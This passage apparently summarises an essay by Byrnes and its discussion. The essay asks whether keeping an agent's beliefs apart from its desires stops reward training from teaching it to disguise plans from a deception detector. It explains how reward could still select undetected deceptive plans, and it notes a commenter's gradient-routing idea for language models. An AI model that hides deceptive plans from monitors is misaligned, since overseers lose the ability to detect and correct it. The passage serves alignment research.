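He thinks a brain-like system could avoid the most direct form of the problem because it would store and update beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, a list of numbers, b, represents a thought or plan, and the agent's desire for it is a weighted sum, w · b. Prediction errors change how the agent forms b, while rewards change only the weights w. A detector connected to b can therefore affect the reward without directly pushing the agent to represent its plans differently. In a language model, by contrast, the same parameters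 produce both the thoughts and the behaviour, and reward changes all of them.

A week after publishing the essay, Byrnes added that this was too simple. If the agent already has two deceptive plans, and only one triggers the detector, reward will strengthen the other whenever the agent happens to try it. The agent might also reach an undetected plan gradually, through plans that trigger the detector less and less. Separating beliefs from desires stops reward from directly creating a disguised plan, but reward can still select one that already exists, and an agent that plans well may have many.

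He doesn't think the human version is very robust either. People can understand that someone is upset and yet, through habits of attention, avoid the usual emotional reaction. He still thinks the approach is worth studying because it isn't obviously doomed.

One commenter suggested that *gradient routing* might create a similar separation in language models. This technique restricts which parameters a given training signal can change, so rewards based on a detector would update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that a language model may have no such parameters, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.
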